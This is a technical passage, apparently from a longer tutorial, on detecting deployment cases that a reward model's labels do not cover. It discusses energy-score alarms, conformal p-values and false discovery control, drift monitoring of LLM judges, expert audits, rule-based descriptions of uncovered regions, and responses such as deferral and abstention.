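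Analysts who will use one held-out set for months may want a guarantee for that set. Bates and colleagues raise the p-values enough that they are valid for at least, say, 90% of held-out sets. With 1,000 held-out cases, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. These larger p-values make the alarm miss more unfamiliar cases.

### Why most alarms can be false

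LeVine and colleagues reported an FPR@95 of 71.46% for the energy score when they translated only the responses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual convention for this metric, which treats familiar cases as the positive class. If LeVine and colleagues followed that convention, a threshold that raises an alarm on 5% of familiar cases misses about 71% of the translated ones.

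In variant B, 40 of the 2,000 deployment cases are contract reviews. If the energy score detects contracts as well as it detects translated responses, it catches about 11 of the 40. It also flags 5% of the other 1,960 cases, which is 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is correct.

| Score and threshold | Contracts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
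| Energy score, usual convention | 11 | 98 | 10% |
| Energy score, opposite convention | 38 | 1,401 | 3% |
| Score that catches every contract, 5% false-alarm rate | 40 | 98 | 29% |

The second row instead assumes that 71% is the share of familiar cases flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Neither reading gives a useful alarm for single cases. The last row shows that most alarms would be false even if the score caught every contract, because familiar cases outnumber contracts 49 to 1. If contracts made up 20% of deployment, about 59% of the energy score's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

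The transfer from translation to contracts is only an illustration, and detection rates vary widely between shifts. Abbas and colleagues tested the energy score on classifiers that detect toxic or harmful text, using eight pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. Its FPR@95 ranged from 35% to 96%, so 71% is not unusual.

### Flagging many cases at once

A developer may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false instead of the share of familiar cases flagged. Statisticians call the expected share of false alarms among all alarms the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $k$ for which

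$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}.$$

It then flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. With $\alpha=10\%$, on average at most a tenth of the alarms are false.

Conformal p-values depend on each other because they all use the same held-out cases. If those cases happen to have low scores, every new p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under this dependence, but again only on average over held-out sets.

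The procedure needs a large held-out set. With 1,000 held-out cases, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. With 2,000 deployment cases and $\alpha=10\%$, the procedure therefore flags either no cases or at least 20. With 10,000 held-out cases, it can flag as few as two.

The procedure also needs a score that sharply separates some unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. If the energy scores of the two groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, the procedure would usually flag nothing in variant B, because no practical threshold would make 90% of alarms correct. So an empty list is not evidence that the labels cover deployment.

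Analysts who want one answer for a whole batch can combine the p-values with Fisher's method, but it raises too many alarms here because it assumes that the p-values are independent. With 2,000 deployment cases and 1,000 held-out ones, the large-sample formula of Bates and colleagues gives a false-alarm rate of about 17% when the analyst intended 5%. They also derive a corrected version of Fisher's method.

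### Monitoring over time

False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. An analyst who tests each week's traffic at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent and nothing has changed. Testing at 0.1% each week keeps the yearly chance near 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect.

Anytime-valid methods let analysts check for changes as often as they like. One such tool, an e-process, is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, if nothing has changed, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses e-processes to monitor products whose answers are graded by a language model, known as an LLM judge. A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger, more expensive one scores a sample. Evidence of a change in the product accumulates separately for each group of items.

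The strong judge may also change without notice if it runs behind another company's interface. *Who Drifted* therefore adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge repeatedly rescores. Changes to the product cannot affect these items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed.

An anchor set cannot detect missing support, because a reward model with fixed weights gives the anchors the same scores every week, even if deployment moves entirely to contract review. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Detecting it takes either new human labels or a test that compares cases, like the tests in the earlier sections.

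Several other quantities take little effort to record. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, rejection rates, disagreement among verifiers, and responses with unusually high reward but weak independent validation. The last of these addresses the energy score's main weakness, which is that it treats highly rewarded responses as familiar.

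### Auditing the reward model with expert labels

To test whether an alarm identifies wrong rewards, experts judge pairs of responses from flagged and unflagged deployment cases. The analyst then compares the reward model's accuracy on the two groups. The experts should not know which group a pair came from or which response the reward model prefers.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs needed in each group is about

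$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $\bar p$ is their average. In Dai and colleagues' first run, accuracy fell from about 76% on supported pairs to 58% on unsupported ones. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 106 comparisons per group, or 212 in all. In their second run the fall was only 9.3 points, from 71.56% to 62.25%, which would take about 400 per group.

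These numbers rest on the assumption that the reward model handles most flagged cases badly. In variant B, only 11 of the 109 cases flagged by the energy score are contracts. If the reward model ranks 80% of ordinary pairs and 50% of contract pairs correctly, its accuracy is 76.9% on flagged cases and 79.5% on unflagged ones. Detecting that difference would take about 3,700 comparisons per group, far more than there are flagged cases. An audit of 106 pairs from each group would probably find no significant difference, and the developer might then dismiss a real problem.

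Experts need to see unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, because 70% accuracy on flagged cases is little evidence that the alarm works if the reward model is only 70% accurate everywhere. Unflagged cases also include the failures the alarm missed. In variant B, about 29 of the 40 contracts are unflagged. A random sample of 100 of the 1,891 unflagged cases would include one or two of these contracts on average, and has about a 79% chance of including at least one. An expert who sees even one contract review can tell the developers that the labelling guidelines excluded it.

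The analyst must weight the flagged and unflagged groups by size to estimate overall accuracy. If 5.5% of deployment cases are flagged, and accuracy is 58% on flagged cases and 76% on the rest, the deployment accuracy is $0.055\times 58\%+0.945\times 76\%\approx 75\%$. The unweighted average over equal samples from each group would be 67%.

This audit is needed even when accuracy on held-out labels is high. Le and colleagues used their drift penalty when training strong models on a weaker model's labels. On held-out data from the same source, these models came within 0.11 points of the controls. On other data sets, they fell 5.45 points short of controls trained on those sets.

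*DualEval* (2026) runs a related check by subject, comparing two reward models with human choices on 120 to 376 pairs in each of four domains, excluding ties. The public reward model matched the human choice on 57.3% of coding pairs and 70.8% of mathematics pairs, and the proprietary one on 73.9% and 87.5%. The samples are small, so each figure has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, but the gap between subjects is still clear. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the pairs as well as the reward models' training data.

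*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system in which human raters label about 300 explanations each week, drawn from those the judge accepted, accepted after revision, or dropped. The sample favours new catalogue items, which the developers also check separately because a threshold set on established content may not suit them. If agreement between the judge and the raters falls, the developers retune the judge, but a person reviews the new version before it goes live.

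Splitting 300 labels evenly over three outcomes would give 100 each, about enough to detect an 18-point difference between two of them. Detecting smaller differences would take several weeks of labels. The developers also add the new labels to their training and validation data, which is a good use of them, but labels used to train the next reward model can't also be used to test it.

### Describing the uncovered region in rules

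An alarm on a single case gives an expert one case to label. A description such as "contract review, in any language" covers every case of that kind, and auditing only those cases avoids the dilution that made the audit above so insensitive. Medical and business researchers have developed methods that produce such descriptions.

*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) presents OverRule, an algorithm that uses short logical rules, such as "age under 30 and female, or married", to describe the region where two groups of patients overlap.

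1. The algorithm learns rules for the support. It looks for the smallest region that contains a set share of the data, such as 98%, by separating real cases from artificial ones spread evenly over the feature space. Each extra rule or condition adds a penalty.
2. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of belonging to each group and marks the cases where no group is too rare.
3. The algorithm learns a further set of rules that approximates those marks within the support.

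Oberst and colleagues keep the support rules separate because a medical practitioner found the output easier to read that way. Separate rules also catch cases that a classifier alone would miss. A classifier may give a balanced probability to a case that resembles neither group, because nothing about the case favours one group over the other.

On data from a job-training trial, where the true overlap region was known from the trial's design, a classifier reached 96% balanced accuracy. Rules with about 21 conditions reached 88%, and an earlier method that describes the region as a single box reached 80%. The rules are less accurate than the classifier, but a person can check them.

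Three clinicians reviewed rules describing the overlap region, meaning patients who might receive either high or low opioid doses after surgery. Most of the rules matched their expectations. One rule divided heart patients by whether they had urinary surgery, which seemed odd until the clinicians realised that hospitals bill catheters under that heading. They struggled with a version that described the region without overlap, because it contained many double negatives. Since developers of reward models need rules for the region their labels don't cover, they should learn those rules directly instead of negating rules for the covered region.

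For reward labels, the features could be the task, the language, the response length and whether a document is attached. Reward labels need overlap in only one direction. Oberst and colleagues have a one-sided version of their method for evaluating treatment policies, which requires data only on the treatments a policy would use. They leave open how well the method scales to many features, and spreading artificial cases evenly over a 4,096-dimensional embedding would not work.

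*Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart, 2021) trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and divides its output into 100 equal bins. It then uses a statistical test, corrected for the number of bins, to find bins that contain cases from only one group and are unlikely to have arisen by chance. A decision tree learns which features distinguish the cases in those bins, and pruning removes branches that describe less than 1% of them. The remaining branches become sentences such as "profile age is greater than 1,500".

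The running example has ten labelled cases for every deployment case. If the two samples had the same distribution, the probability that two cases in a bin both came from deployment would be only about 0.8%, so small gaps can be significant. The 40 contracts of variant B would be overwhelming evidence of a gap, provided that the classifier puts them in bins of their own.

Wolf and colleagues tested the method on one company's marketing emails. They removed from one group all customers with profiles 1,500 to 1,800 days old who had received an email in the last 50 days, and the method found the missing segment. This is an easy test because it has only one artificial gap, defined by two simple thresholds. The method also scores the cases its classifier was trained on, so a classifier that memorises them would create empty bins where there is no gap. Cross-fitting would prevent this. Wolf and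 colleagues aim to detect gaps that more data would never fill, but an empty bin could also mean that such cases are very rare.

### Responses to an alarm

When an alarm goes off, developers can ignore the reward for that case, ask an expert, collect more labels of the same kind, or stop using the reward model for the whole region. The best choice depends on how precise the alarm is. The table shows how many of the reward model's ranking errors experts would correct in variant B, with the same accuracies as before.

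| Cases sent to experts | Errors corrected per 100 judgements |
|---|---|
| Random deployment cases | 21 |
| Cases flagged by the energy score | 23 |
| Contract reviews, found by a rule | 50 |

Deferring to experts on the energy score's alarms is hardly better than deferring at random. Abstaining on them helps even less. Discarding the 109 flagged cases raises accuracy on the rest from 79.4% to 79.5%, while discarding the 40 contracts raises it to 80%.

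Abbas and colleagues found a similar contrast in experiments on abstention. They removed the cases that looked least familiar to a toxicity classifier and measured its error on the remainder. Removing cases by energy score barely reduced the error on any data they tried. They also trained a detector on unfamiliar examples written by a language model. When they discarded 20% of a mixture of two toxicity data sets, this detector removed 60% of the unfamiliar cases, compared with 34% for DICE, an existing score.

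They applied the same idea to a reward model, Starling-RM-7B, which ranks 98% of chat pairs on RewardBench correctly but only 58% of reasoning pairs. A small classifier on top of the frozen reward model separated the two categories with 94.8% accuracy when trained on synthetic examples and 95.2% when trained on real ones. Developers could then discard the rewards for reasoning prompts. This works partly because mathematics and code are easy to tell from chat. It also requires developers to know the weak category already, in this case from labelled benchmarks, so it would not find a weakness that nobody had looked for.

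Developers can defer to a stronger model instead of an expert. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends pairs on which the reward model is uncertain to a judge that reasons before answering. On reward-model benchmarks, this beat calling the judge on random pairs at the same cost, and it also improved reinforcement learning. Random calls are the right baseline, as the table above suggests. The judge never sees pairs on which the reward model is confident but wrong.

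*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same requirement for judges that are weaker than the system they oversee. Such a judge has to seek further guidance when needed, so its uncertainty must be well calibrated against the most reliable judgement available. The paper notes that a model needs no separate calibration step when it trains on the target distribution with a suitable loss. Reward models do train with such a loss, but on the labelled distribution instead of the target distribution.

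Recent work adds statistical guarantees to abstention. In *SCOPE* (2026), an LLM judge that compares two responses abstains often enough to keep its error rate on the remaining pairs below a chosen target. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge returns a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the response people prefer. It picks a single winner only when a further test certifies the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on.

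*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested conformal sets, which give a range of possible ratings instead of one, for four judges and four criteria of summary quality. The sets contained the human rating at least as often as the target rate required in all 16 combinations. For fluency, consistency and relevance, different judges tended to produce wide sets for the same documents, so width reflected how hard a document was to rate. For coherence, the judges hardly agreed on which documents got wide sets.

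All these guarantees come from calibration on labelled cases and assume that new cases come from the same distribution. In variant B the calibration pairs include no contracts, so a judge could meet a 10% error target on ordinary pairs and be wrong on every contract it accepts. Conformal sets are also wide where people's ratings are hard to predict, and more labels may not fix that.

Collecting labels is the only response that adds information about the reward in the uncovered region. A rule makes this practical because experts can write or select 106 contract comparisons directly instead of waiting for them to appear in traffic, where contracts make up 2% of cases. Analysts then have to choose a new threshold using a held-out set that includes contracts, or the old alarm will keep flagging cases that the labels now cover.

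Restricting use is the quickest response when the region is easy to describe and errors would be serious. During reinforcement learning, developers can remove contract prompts from training. Giving flagged responses a low reward instead teaches the assistant to avoid whatever triggers the alarm, including good answers flagged by mistake. With 98 false alarms for every 11 correct ones, most of the penalized responses would be ordinary ones.
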